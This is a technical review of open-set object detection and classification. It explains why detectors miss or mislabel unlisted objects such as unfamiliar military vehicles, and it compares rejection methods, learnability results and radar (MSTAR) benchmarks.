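Dhamija and colleagues make the same criticism of yes-or-no scoring, and RetinaNet's weaker results in their test are consistent with it. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also score each class separately, so the 2025 comparison already includes this design.

Other types of classifier do limit the region. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability once an input is far enough from all those examples. Such a network would not label the barge with high confidence. It could still label the shelled tank a truck, because the tank's features are close to those of the trucks in the training data.

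## How a detector learns to ignore objects nobody labelled

Most of the unknown objects in the comparison by Montoya and colleagues got no box. Some may have looked too little like anything in the training data. But a detector can also learn to suppress objects, because its training images contain many things that are not on its label list.

Suppose a training image for the five-class detector shows two trucks and, some distance away, a tracked rocket launcher. The labellers draw boxes round the trucks but not the launcher, because none of the five classes covers it.

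### How the launcher becomes a background example

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, describe a detector with two parts. A region-proposal network suggests regions that may contain an object, and a second part classifies them. Training works roughly like this:

1. The region-proposal network places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each of about 2,400 positions in the image, or some 21,600 boxes in all.
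2. The software compares each box with the labelled ones. Its measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as an object if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7, or if no other box fits that label better. Of the rest, a box counts as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The remaining boxes play no part.
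3. The software draws a random sample of 256 boxes, at most half of them objects, and adjusts the network so that its objectness scores fit these answers better.
4. The second part receives the highest-scoring regions. A region with an IoU above 0.5 takes the class of the labelled object, and other regions serve as background examples.

A box that fits the launcher perfectly does not overlap either truck, so its IoU with both is zero and it counts as background, just as a box on bare ground does. A footnote in the paper defines objectness as membership of a set of object classes as opposed to background, and in practice that set is the list of classes labelled for training.

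When the expected answer is "background", the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log p

Here p is the probability that the model gives to background. For a launcher that looks like a tank, a half-trained model might give a p of only 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. For bare ground, it might give 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The launcher's loss is about 22 times as large. With softmax, the gradient on the background logit has size 1 − p, so it is nine times as large for the launcher as for the bare ground.

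The unlabelled objects that look most like targets therefore produce the strongest corrections. Labelled tanks and trucks produce corrections in the opposite direction, so the model tends to learn the features that distinguish the unlabelled launcher from them and to treat those features as signs of background. A detector trained on xView, which has no class that fits a tank, would likewise learn to treat any tank in the images as background.

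### Which regions the software samples

The damage depends on how often the launcher is sampled as background. Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* that the region-proposal network draws its background examples at random from a huge number of boxes, so few of them fall squarely on an unlabelled object. The second part of the detector lacks this protection because it works with far fewer regions, which the first part selected because they look like objects.

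Some training methods make the problem worse by concentrating on difficult examples. Hard-example mining picks the regions with the highest loss, which may well be the unlabelled objects. Focal loss, common in single-stage detectors, usually multiplies the loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the expected answer. The launcher's loss falls from 2.30 to 1.87, while the bare ground's falls from 0.11 to 0.001, so the ratio between them grows from 22 to almost 1,800. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (2020) proposes reversing the direction of the correction when the model strongly doubts that a region is background.

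Another option is to take background examples only from regions near labelled objects. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes how an earlier detector, Fast R-CNN, did this by using only regions with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as background. An unlabelled launcher far from any labelled object would then not be treated as background, but most of the real background would be discarded too. Wu and colleagues found that a rule of this kind reduced average precision from 76.8 to 74.7 when they deleted 30% of the labels from a training set, but raised it from 69.1 to 71.4 when they deleted half. Keeping the distant regions but giving them less weight worked better in both cases.

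The same experiment suggests that detectors are fairly robust to losing some of a class's labels. Deleting 30% of the labels lowered average precision only from 81.3 to 76.8. The detector still gave unlabelled objects fairly high scores, but its scores for correct detections fell, so performance dropped more at high score thresholds. However, every class in that experiment kept 70% of its labels, from which the detector could still learn what to look for, whereas a class that is not on the list has no labels at all.

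In *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World*, Saito, Hu and colleagues tested this harder case by training a detector on COCO photographs with labels for only 20 of the 80 classes. Each time the detector processed an image, an unlabelled object had a 17.4% chance of being used as a background example in the second part. If each pass is independent, about 90% of such objects will be used this way at least once in 12 passes.

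Average recall on the 60 unlabelled classes is the share of their objects that a detector finds with at most 100 boxes per image, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well a box must fit. The region-proposal network alone scored 22.9, but the complete detector scored only 10.9, so the detector's second part discarded many objects that the network had found. Taking background examples mostly from inside labelled boxes raised the complete detector's score to 18.0.

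Saito and colleagues got better results by changing the images. They cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto a background enlarged from a small patch of the same photograph. A patch that small seldom contains a recognisable object. Average recall rose to 30.8. But the method needs the exact outline of each labelled object, and outlines take longer to draw than boxes.

### Scoring how well a box fits

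Removing unlabelled objects from the background examples only partly solves the problem. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, also trained detectors on 20 COCO classes and tested them on the other 60. A standard Faster R-CNN, adapted to separate objects from background without naming them, had an average recall of 25.5. Recall rose to 28.7 when the researchers used the hidden labels to keep the other 60 classes out of the background examples. Even with those objects removed, a network trained to separate 20 classes from the background learns what those 20 classes look like.

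Their Object Localization Network (OLN) drops the choice between object and background. Its first part estimates how well a location is centred on an object, and its second part estimates the box's IoU with that object. In the first part, the localisation score trains only on boxes that overlap a labelled object by more than 0.3, so a launcher standing by itself never appears as a negative example. The final objectness score combines the two estimates:

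objectness = √(centredness × estimated IoU)

OLN's average recall was 32.7, but it fell to 26.5 when the researchers put an object-or-background classifier back into both parts of the detector. They also tested whether Faster R-CNN would do as well if it were trained with fewer background examples. Cutting these from 128 to one in each sample of 256 lowered its recall from 25.5 to 21.8, because a classifier needs examples of both objects and background.

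OLN still learns what a good fit looks like from labelled objects alone. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) argues that this implicitly biases it towards the known classes. A detector trained on compact vehicles may locate the edges of a long pontoon bridge poorly.

### Giving unlabelled objects a provisional label

UNKAD, the method that Fontanel and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes use of the unlabelled objects instead of avoiding them. It adds an "unknown" class and generates the training examples for it automatically:

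1. The region-proposal network trains on the labelled objects in the usual way. The software then looks for regions that score well above the average for labelled objects (more than one standard deviation) but have an IoU of at most 0.3 with any label. It gives these the provisional label "unknown", known as a pseudo-label.
2. The classifier trains on the known classes and the pseudo-labelled regions.
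3. The region-proposal network trains again, this time with the unknown objects included, and the software produces a new set of pseudo-labels.
4. The classifier trains again on the new set.

This only works if the region-proposal network detects unlabelled objects. Fontanel and colleagues report that a standard network gave regions on unknown objects an average objectness of 0.97, against 0.98 for known ones. That average covers only regions that match an object, so it does not count the objects that got no region or show how many patches of background scored just as highly. The result therefore need not contradict Kim and colleagues, whose test measured something different.

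UNKAD's final results were poor. It found 5.19% of the unknown objects, and only 2.83% of its "unknown" boxes matched one. Other rejection methods, applied to a normally trained detector, found between 2.4% and 3.8% of them. The 2.83% figure is probably too low, since some unmatched boxes may contain real objects that COCO's labellers did not mark. Even so, an analyst would have to look through about 35 boxes for each labelled unknown object. Pseudo-labels also can't help with a launcher that the first round of training has taught the network to ignore, because the launcher will not score highly enough to receive a pseudo-label.

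### OSR-ViT and the ship test

*OSR-ViT* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Duke University and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, criticises earlier research for ignoring whether detectors find unknown objects at all. The tests of Miller and Dhamija penalise a detector for mislabelling an unknown object but not for missing it. Later methods flag unknown objects only when the proposal stage happens to pick them out. The criticism is a little too sweeping, since research on detectors that learn new classes over time did measure unknown recall (the share of unknown objects found), as the paper partly acknowledges.

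OSR-ViT has two separately trained parts. The first is a proposal network that returns 100 regions, each with an objectness score, and has a setting that shifts it towards known classes or towards objects in general. The second part crops each region and passes it to DINOv2, a large vision model already trained on a vast collection of images. A small classifier on top produces logits for the known classes, and the system uses an energy score calculated from those logits to determine whether to label the region "unknown". Developers can replace either part without retraining the other, so a military user could use a proposal network built for its own sensor.

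The most relevant test used ShipRSImageNet, a collection of overhead coastal images in which ships are labelled by 50 fine-grained classes. The researchers held out the "other" ship categories as unknowns, which left about 2,000 labelled ships for training.

| Detector | Average recall, all ships | Average precision, known classes | Best AOSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 58.6 | 60.8 | 40.9 |
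| OLN | 59.7 | 61.3 | 46.9 |
| OSR-ViT | 64.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |

The recall column counts known and unknown ships together, regardless of the labels the detector gives them, so it does not show how many of the additional ships were unknown. OLN is only 1.1 points ahead of Faster R-CNN here, compared with 7.2 on the everyday photographs. A likely reason is that an unlisted ship still looks like a ship, so even a network that has overfitted to the listed ships can often find it. A radar decoy on a beach would be a harder test.

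Average open-set precision (AOSP) summarises the trade-off between labelling known objects correctly and finding unknown ones. It is the mean of the detector's average precision on known classes at 21 targets for unknown recall, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. Average precision is measured at the lowest rejection threshold that reaches each target, and a target the detector cannot reach counts as zero.

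Suppose one detector can find up to 60% of unknown objects, and so meets 13 of the 21 recall targets, with a known-class precision of 0.50 at each. Its AOSP is 13 × 0.50 / 21, or 0.31. A second detector reaches 80%, or 17 targets, with a precision of 0.45, and scores 0.36. The second scores higher because it meets more targets, although it is less precise on known classes. AOSP also weights all 21 targets equally, including those that no user would choose.

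### From the object to the analyst

An unknown object has to pass several steps before a person sees it marked as unknown. Suppose 100 rocket launchers appear in a set of images. The proposal stage finds 60% of them, half of those pass the score threshold, and the rejection step flags 70% of the remainder:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.21

Of 100 launchers, only 21 reach the analyst as "unknown". Nine more appear under the name of a listed class, and 70 do not appear at all. A perfect rejection step would raise the 21 only to 30, because it can act only on the objects that reach it. Lowering the score threshold so that 80% pass would raise it to 34, but would also let through more false boxes.

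In *NEST*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed 15,704 unknown objects in everyday photographs through a more recent type of detector, trained on 20 classes. A version with outputs for only the known classes placed a candidate box on 67.3% of the unknown objects and gave every boxed object a known label. It labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases.

Adding a "not known" output almost eliminated the wrong labels, but the detector then found only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It keeps the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image, and patches of background displaced 61.1% of the unknown objects. Background also counts as "not known", and its median score was 0.84, compared with 0.69 for unknown objects. The researchers think unknown objects scored lower because they often resemble known ones.

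The NEST detector's solution resembles OLN. It uses a separate score, trained only on boxes that overlap labelled objects, to estimate how well each box fits an object and choose which 100 to keep. With this score, the detector found 43.5% of the unknown objects, against 24.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison, while precision on known classes fell by less than a point. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) warns that a detector can inflate its recall on unknown objects by drawing many boxes. The NEST detector does use more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects than the other detectors do, but when all of them used the same number, it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

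These results are a better guide than those of OSR-ViT to the current state of the art on everyday photographs. They cannot be compared with the ship figures, because NEST's recall counts only unknown objects that the detector also labels "unknown", and any box with an IoU of at least 0.5 counts as a match.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to assign each unknown object to a broader group, such as "vehicle" or "animal". The label "unknown vehicle" is much more useful to an analyst than "unknown". With 60 classes known and 20 unknown, the system found and correctly grouped 26.7% of the unknown objects.

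### What counts as an object

All these recall figures depend on a list of objects the detector should have found, and the instruction "find every object" doesn't specify what belongs on that list. In Kim and colleagues' tests, OLN marked the handle and head of a cleaning brush as two separate objects, which they counted as an error. In an overhead image, a detector could just as reasonably box a tank, its turret, the trailer behind it or the crates beside it.

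Incomplete labels make this worse, because a box on an unlabelled object looks like a mistake. Some researchers therefore test on images in which everything is labelled. Kim and colleagues labelled all 1,277 objects in 109 pictures of bins used by robots, and cropped out the surroundings because it was hard to say which things there were objects. *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses a fully labelled collection made for robot grasping. Almost anything a robot can pick up from a bin is an object, but there is no such natural limit on what counts as an object in a port or on a battlefield.

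Hosoya and colleagues can measure precision on unknown objects because they fix a broad category in advance, but their results were modest. The best method for both unknown animals and unknown vehicles was a simple baseline that compares the two highest class scores of an ordinary detector. It averaged 41.8 on animals and only 18.7 on vehicles. The best average on traffic signs was 9.9.

For animals and vehicles, the researchers removed the labels of unknown objects from the training images but left the objects in place, so the detectors may have learned to treat them as background. This cannot fully explain the low scores, because for traffic signs they removed the images that contained unknown signs.

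Four years later, *Beyond Proposals* (2026) still describes the task as ill-posed when "unknown" means any class absent from training. Choosing a broad category to detect solves this problem only for the objects that category covers. If a force chooses "ground vehicle", a detector that ignores a drone-launching rail in a field still meets the force's requirement.

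## Methods that let a classifier answer "unknown"

Finding an unlisted object helps an analyst only if the classifier can decline to give it a listed name. Nearly every method for this calculates a familiarity score S for the image or region and compares it with a rejection threshold t:

output = the highest-scoring class if S ≥ t, otherwise "unknown"

The methods differ mainly in how they calculate S. Many are post-hoc, meaning developers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) says post-hoc methods are popular mainly because they need neither retraining nor examples of unknown objects.

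Researchers often set the threshold t so that 95% of known test images pass, then report the share of unknown images that also pass, called the false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. Given 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images, a system with an FPR95 of 40% wrongly rejects 50 known images and gives 400 unknown ones a listed name.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016, is the largest softmax share:

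S = max over the classes of (share of the class)

For the tank under its metal shell, S was 0.908, the share for "truck", so any threshold up to that value accepts the wrong label. The score can also lead to the rejection of objects that are on the list. A half-hidden vehicle that could be either a tank or an armoured personnel carrier might get shares of 0.49 and 0.48 for those labels, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes both errors to treating doubt about which listed label is right as a sign that the object is not on the list. The score measures only that doubt, which can be high or low whether or not the object is listed.

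The energy score, from 2020, keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

S = log(sum of e^(logit) over all the classes)

(Strictly, energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy.) Adding 6 to every logit of the shelled tank shows the difference:

| | Logits | Largest softmax share | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 5, 1.5, −1 | 0.908 | 5.10 |
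| 6 added to each | 8, 7, 11, 7.5, 5 | 0.908 | 11.10 |

Adding 6 to every logit multiplies every e^(logit) by e^6. This leaves the softmax share unchanged but raises the energy score by 6. The largest logit, which some researchers use as a score by itself, also rises by 6.

Logit levels are useful because unknown images tend to produce weaker features than known ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for preferring the largest logit to the largest softmax share. If real trucks usually have energy scores between 8 and 12, the shelled tank's 5.10 marks it as unfamiliar. But training does not guarantee this pattern, because the ordinary loss depends only on the softmax shares and does not require low logits for unfamiliar objects. If the shell's flat sides activate the truck features as strongly as a real truck does, the energy score will be high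 too.

### Distance to class centres

Another family of methods looks at the features that the network passes to its last layer. The usual version, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the average feature vector of each class in the training data and measures how far a new object lies from the nearest one:

S = −min over the classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the object's feature vector, μ is the centre of a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where class members vary little.

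Suppose trucks average 10 on one feature and 4 on another, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the two features vary independently. An object at (12, 4) is one standard deviation from the centre, so its squared distance, measured in standard deviations, is 1. An object at (10, 6) is equally far from the centre in a straight line, but it is four standard deviations away on the second feature, so its squared distance is 16.

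A distance score limits how far an object can be from a known class and still receive its label, so it would reject the 40-metre barge that the length-based classifier confidently labelled a truck. The score fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish the unknown object from the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

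Larger networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier the features of both known and unknown images, though no developer would have the unknown ones, and it still could not fully separate the harder collections from the known images. They also found that many features only add noise to the distance. Keeping the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that helped with one collection of unknowns could hurt with another, so a developer who doesn't know which unknown objects will appear can't tell which directions to keep.

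### Reconstruction error

A reconstruction method trains a network to compress images of the known classes into a short code and rebuild them from it. The score is the negative of the rebuilding error:

S = −(sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels)

A network trained only on known objects should rebuild images of unfamiliar ones badly, so a bad reconstruction can be used to label an object "unknown". This fails if the network has learned parts that many objects share, such as straight edges and flat panels, because it can then rebuild the shelled tank quite well. It can also rebuild an ordinary truck badly if the truck stands on an unusual background.

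Generative models that estimate how probable an image is, rather than reconstructing it, have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models assigned higher probabilities to unknown images than to known ones.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, was the first deep-learning method designed for open-set recognition. It combines distances with logits and gives the network an extra "unknown" output without retraining it:

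1. Run the training images through the network. For each class, average the logit vectors (the lists of all the class logits) of the images that the network labels correctly. The result is the mean activation vector of the class.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class mean. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest for each class.
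3. For a new image, take the few classes with the highest logits. Measure the image's distance to each of their means, and use the Weibull curve to turn the distance into a probability p that the image is an outlier for that class.
4. Reduce each of these logits: revised logit = logit × (1 − r × p). The weight r is largest for the top class and smaller for the classes below it.
5. Add up the amounts removed and use the total as the logit of "unknown".
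6. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Answer "unknown" if that output has the largest share, or if the largest share is below a threshold.

For the shelled tank, suppose OpenMax revises only the top two classes, with a weight of 1 for "truck" and 0.5 for "tank". If the outlier probability is 0.9 for "truck" and 0.8 for "tank", the truck logit falls from 5 to 0.5 and the tank logit from 2 to 1.2. The logit for "unknown" is the sum of the amounts removed, 4.5 and 0.8, so it is 5.3, and "unknown" gets a share of 0.94. But if the image is close enough to the average truck that the outlier probability for "truck" is only 0.2, the truck logit falls only to 4, and "truck" has the largest share, 0.76.

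Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open-space risk, though only in the space of logit vectors, not of images. They tested it on 50,000 ImageNet photographs of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images that an algorithm had generated to draw confident wrong answers. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images, but those are poor models of an unfamiliar vehicle. The researchers expect it to have trouble with unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. For example, an unlisted species of shark can produce a logit vector too similar to a listed one's to be rejected, which is why step 6 also keeps the ordinary threshold.

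### Training with stand-in unknowns

Developers who can retrain the classifier may show it stand-ins, images from outside the label set, and penalise it for being confident about them. This is outlier exposure. Its loss has two parts, where K is the number of classes:

known image: −log(share of the correct class)

stand-in: −(1/K) × (sum of log(share) over all K classes)

A weight sets how much the stand-in part of the loss counts. That part is smallest when all the shares are equal. With five classes, its minimum is log 5, or 1.61, whereas the shares from the shelled tank would give 3.40. Training on such an image would therefore push the five logits towards each other.

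Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, use the same two terms under the name Entropic Open-Set loss. Their Objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector that enters the last layer:

known image: λ × (ξ − length)² if the length is below ξ, otherwise 0

stand-in: λ × length²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and ξ is the minimum feature vector length for known objects. If ξ is 10, a truck whose vector has length 7 and a stand-in whose vector has length 3 both receive a penalty of 9λ. Training thus makes the network respond strongly to known objects and weakly to everything else. If the last layer adds no constants, a feature vector of zero produces equal logits and therefore equal shares.

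The Objectosphere loss constrains the network less than an "other" class does. To put a bus, a tractor and a haystack in one class, the network has to move their features into one region. Under the Objectosphere loss, the haystack can keep any features it shares with a tank as long as the response is weak.

The researchers compared the losses at the threshold where 1% of unknown images get a known label, and the table gives the share of known images that the network still labels correctly there. In one test, the known classes were handwritten digits, the stand-ins were Latin letters and the unknowns were Devanagari characters. In the other, the known classes were the ten in CIFAR-10, the stand-ins were half of the broad groups in CIFAR-100 and the unknowns were part of the other half.

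| Training | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 7.8% | 23.4% |
| Background class | 75.3% | 34.3% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 95.8% | 35.0% |
| Objectosphere | 96.6% | 36.0% |
| Objectosphere, share multiplied by length | not reported | 43.3% |

On photographs, even the best version misses more than half of the known objects when false labels are held to 1%. The gain over a plain background class is also far smaller than on digits.

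### Which stand-ins to choose

The same researchers found that the result can depend on the choice of stand-ins. Training the digit network with CIFAR photographs as stand-ins made it no better at rejecting letters, but training it with letters did make it better at rejecting photographs. Letters resemble digits, so to reject them the network has to learn a tight boundary around the digits, which also excludes photographs. Photographs are so different from digits that a much looser boundary is enough to reject them.

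*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) tested methods for rejecting unknown objects on collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, with some models or species in each held out as unknowns. Most methods rejected around 80% or more of the images from a different collection, such as butterflies shown to a bird classifier. For held-out members of the same collection, every method rejected fewer than 30% in three of the four collections. Outlier exposure improved rejection of images from other collections but did not reliably beat the plain softmax score on held-out members of the same one. In a plot of the features, the stand-in outliers surrounded the butterflies but left a gap close to the known birds, where many of the unknown birds lay.

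They tried to fill the gap by blending known images with stand-ins, either by averaging the pixels or by pasting part of one image into the other. If a known image makes up a fraction m of the blend, the network should give its class a share of

m + (1 − m)/K

With five classes and a blend that is 60% truck, the target is 0.68 for "truck" and 0.08 for each of the other four. Confidence then falls gradually as images become less like the known classes. This method matched or beat the others on both kinds of unknown, and it needs no labels for the stand-ins. But a truck blended with a sofa is not a rocket launcher, so a developer would have to test how well the blends cover the real objects that the classifier might mistake for known classes.

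Some methods generate images of unknown objects instead of collecting stand-ins. OSRCI, for example, trains an image generator to produce pictures that look like the training data but belong to none of the known classes. Zhao and colleagues object that such methods are complicated to train and depend on assumptions about what unknown objects look like, so the generated images may not represent real unknown objects. The reported benefit is also small. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, OSRCI raised AUROC from 57.7% to 58.6%.

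### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

Vaze and colleagues improved results on that benchmark much more by training an ordinary classifier better. They trained for longer, varied the training images more and used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below one. These changes raised AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7% with the largest softmax share as the score. Using the largest logit instead gave 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for the best earlier method. OSRCI with the same improvements reached only 62.6%.

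They had started from the finding that, across the standard small benchmarks, accuracy on known classes and AUROC for rejecting unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. On ImageNet, across networks of very different designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. They explain that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, so low confidence indicates a likely error. This is plausible, but calibration on the known classes doesn't guarantee anything about objects outside them.

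Unknown classes were still much harder to detect when they resembled the known ones. For a classifier trained on 50 types of aircraft, AUROC was 90.7% on the easier unlisted types and 82.3% on the harder ones. On ImageNet, choosing unknown classes close to the known ones lowered performance by five to six points, while increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6. The openness formula only counts classes, so it would wrongly rank the increase in number as the harder change.

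*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a follow-up by a group that includes Vaze, reports that the link may not hold for OOD detection, where the unknown images often come from an entirely different collection.

In the most careful test, Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post-hoc scores to each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Up to the standard version's accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate versions tended to be better at rejecting unknown objects, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, close to zero. Many of the less accurate versions had received adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so even the positive correlation partly reflects one unusual group.

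They attribute the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy by blending images or discouraging extreme outputs. These techniques push the features closer together and narrow the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown objects overlap more. The SCALE and ReAct scores, which adjust the network's internal activations, declined a lot, while other scores barely declined. A team that already has a competent classifier therefore can't take a further gain in accuracy as evidence of better rejection, and has to measure rejection again whenever it changes the training method.

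### When rejection can be learned at all

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, proves that, in general, no algorithm can learn to reject unknown objects reliably from known examples alone.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" defines out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its family of models allows as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown data in a specified set.

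If the set includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the models label the same objects as unknown. This is because known and unknown objects can have the same measurements. If some 8-metre objects are trucks and others are rocket launchers, and length is the only measurement, no rule can classify them all correctly. The best rule also depends on how common the launchers are, and the training data do not include that information.

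Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable under these assumptions:

- The algorithm must cope with every combination of known and unknown data that do not overlap.
- For any input, at least one model in the family would call it unknown.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern of labels its models can fit. Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet this condition.
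- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a model in the family can accept as known.

In the length example, suppose the training trucks include one of 8.2 metres and one of 8.9, with none between them. Trucks may come in every length and the sample happened to miss 8.5 metres, or no truck may be that long and every 8.5-metre object may be a launcher. The training data fit both cases, but the correct answer for an 8.5-metre object is "truck" in the first and "unknown" in the second. More examples make the gaps smaller, but an unknown class could still fit inside one.

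The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every set of unknown objects, but rejection may still work on a particular set. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions. One is that only finitely many kinds of known data are possible and that, for each kind, a single rule comes close to the lowest error on the known data and on every unknown distribution that could accompany it. Detection is also learnable if known and unknown data do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the models are flexible enough. Digital images meet the finite-input condition, but a 100-by-100-pixel grey image with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible versions, so the guarantee could require more training images than anyone could collect.

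Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between known and unknown data is not enough to make detection learnable, even when the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. However, detection becomes learnable in this weaker sense if known and unknown data are always more than some minimum distance apart. If that distance is half a metre, the algorithm can safely accept any object whose length is within half a metre of a training truck's. The trucks of 8.2 and 8.9 metres then cover every length from 7.7 to 9.4 metres, so the 8.5-metre object must be a truck.

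They suggest that existing methods may work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks often have such convenient properties. A barge probably lies far from the trucks in a network's feature space. There is no reason to expect the same of an opponent's vehicle under a shell, particularly if the crew built the shell to look like something else.

### The strongest methods in 2025 and 2026

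OpenOOD, the main public benchmark for post-hoc methods, tests ImageNet classifiers on several collections of unknown images. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the best average on it for Swin-T, a transformer network. Its score, VNS, measures how much a new image would add to the diversity of the training features. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain unknown classes relatively similar to ImageNet's, while iNaturalist contains nature photographs that are less similar. The average covers these three collections and two others.

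| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNS | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% | 39.2% |
| RMDS++ (a distance method) | 84.1% | 51.1% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| GEN (uses the softmax shares) | 79.2% | 48.0% | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Largest softmax share | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| ASH (trims internal activations) | 95.7% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

Even the best method gives a known label to 70% of the unknown images in SSB-Hard. ASH does worse than guessing here, with an average AUROC of 45.4%, although Krumpl and colleagues list it among the methods with strong results on large benchmarks. A method's rank with one network is therefore a poor guide to its rank with another. Published rankings can also mix results from different experiments. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for instance, takes its comparison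 figures from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, and leaves gaps where neither has one.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer and harder test, collects 655 unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set, after a separate project had relabelled all 50,000 images in it. The best of 21 methods had an FPR95 on these unknown images 3.8 times that of the best method on NINCO. The unknown images come from the same source as the known ones, so a method probably gets less help from differences in style and has to rely more on the object itself. An unlisted vehicle filmed by the same drone as the listed ones presents a similar problem.

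Most of these methods also have settings to tune. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed most of the methods on CIFAR and ImageNet, and it searches for new settings on each of its benchmarks, which include medical and industrial images. Where a benchmark provides a validation set with unknown images, the search uses it. A team working with radar would have to collect its own examples of unlisted objects for tuning and keep them separate from those in the final test.

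## What rejection methods achieve on military vehicles, ships and drones

Most tests of rejection on military vehicles use MSTAR, a radar dataset. Classifiers trained on all ten of its vehicle types make almost no mistakes, but results for rejecting unlisted objects are much less consistent. Across vehicles, ships and drones, AUROC ranges from below 50% to above 95%, and it can change greatly depending on which classes the experimenter treats as unknown.

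### MSTAR and the hold-out protocol

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released MSTAR in the late 1990s. Nine of its vehicles are Soviet designs: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, two similar personnel carriers (BTR-60 and BTR-70), the BRDM-2 scout car, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun and a truck. The tenth is a bulldozer. The images are small crops that researchers call chips, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) notes that the vehicles sit in the centre of them.

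In the standard test, a network trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar beam's angle below horizontal) and classifies chips taken at 15°. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used 3,671 chips for training and 3,203 for testing, and a modern network labelled 99.1% of the test chips correctly.

Researchers test rejection by leaving some types out of training and including them in the test, as Miller and colleagues did with photographs. This hold-out protocol needs no new images, but it limits the unknowns to types already in the collection.

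These tests are narrow by the openness measure of Scheirer and colleagues. With seven known types and three held out, openness is 1 − √(14/17), or 9%. It is 57% for the photograph benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, and would be 64% for a seven-class system that encountered 100 kinds of object in the field.

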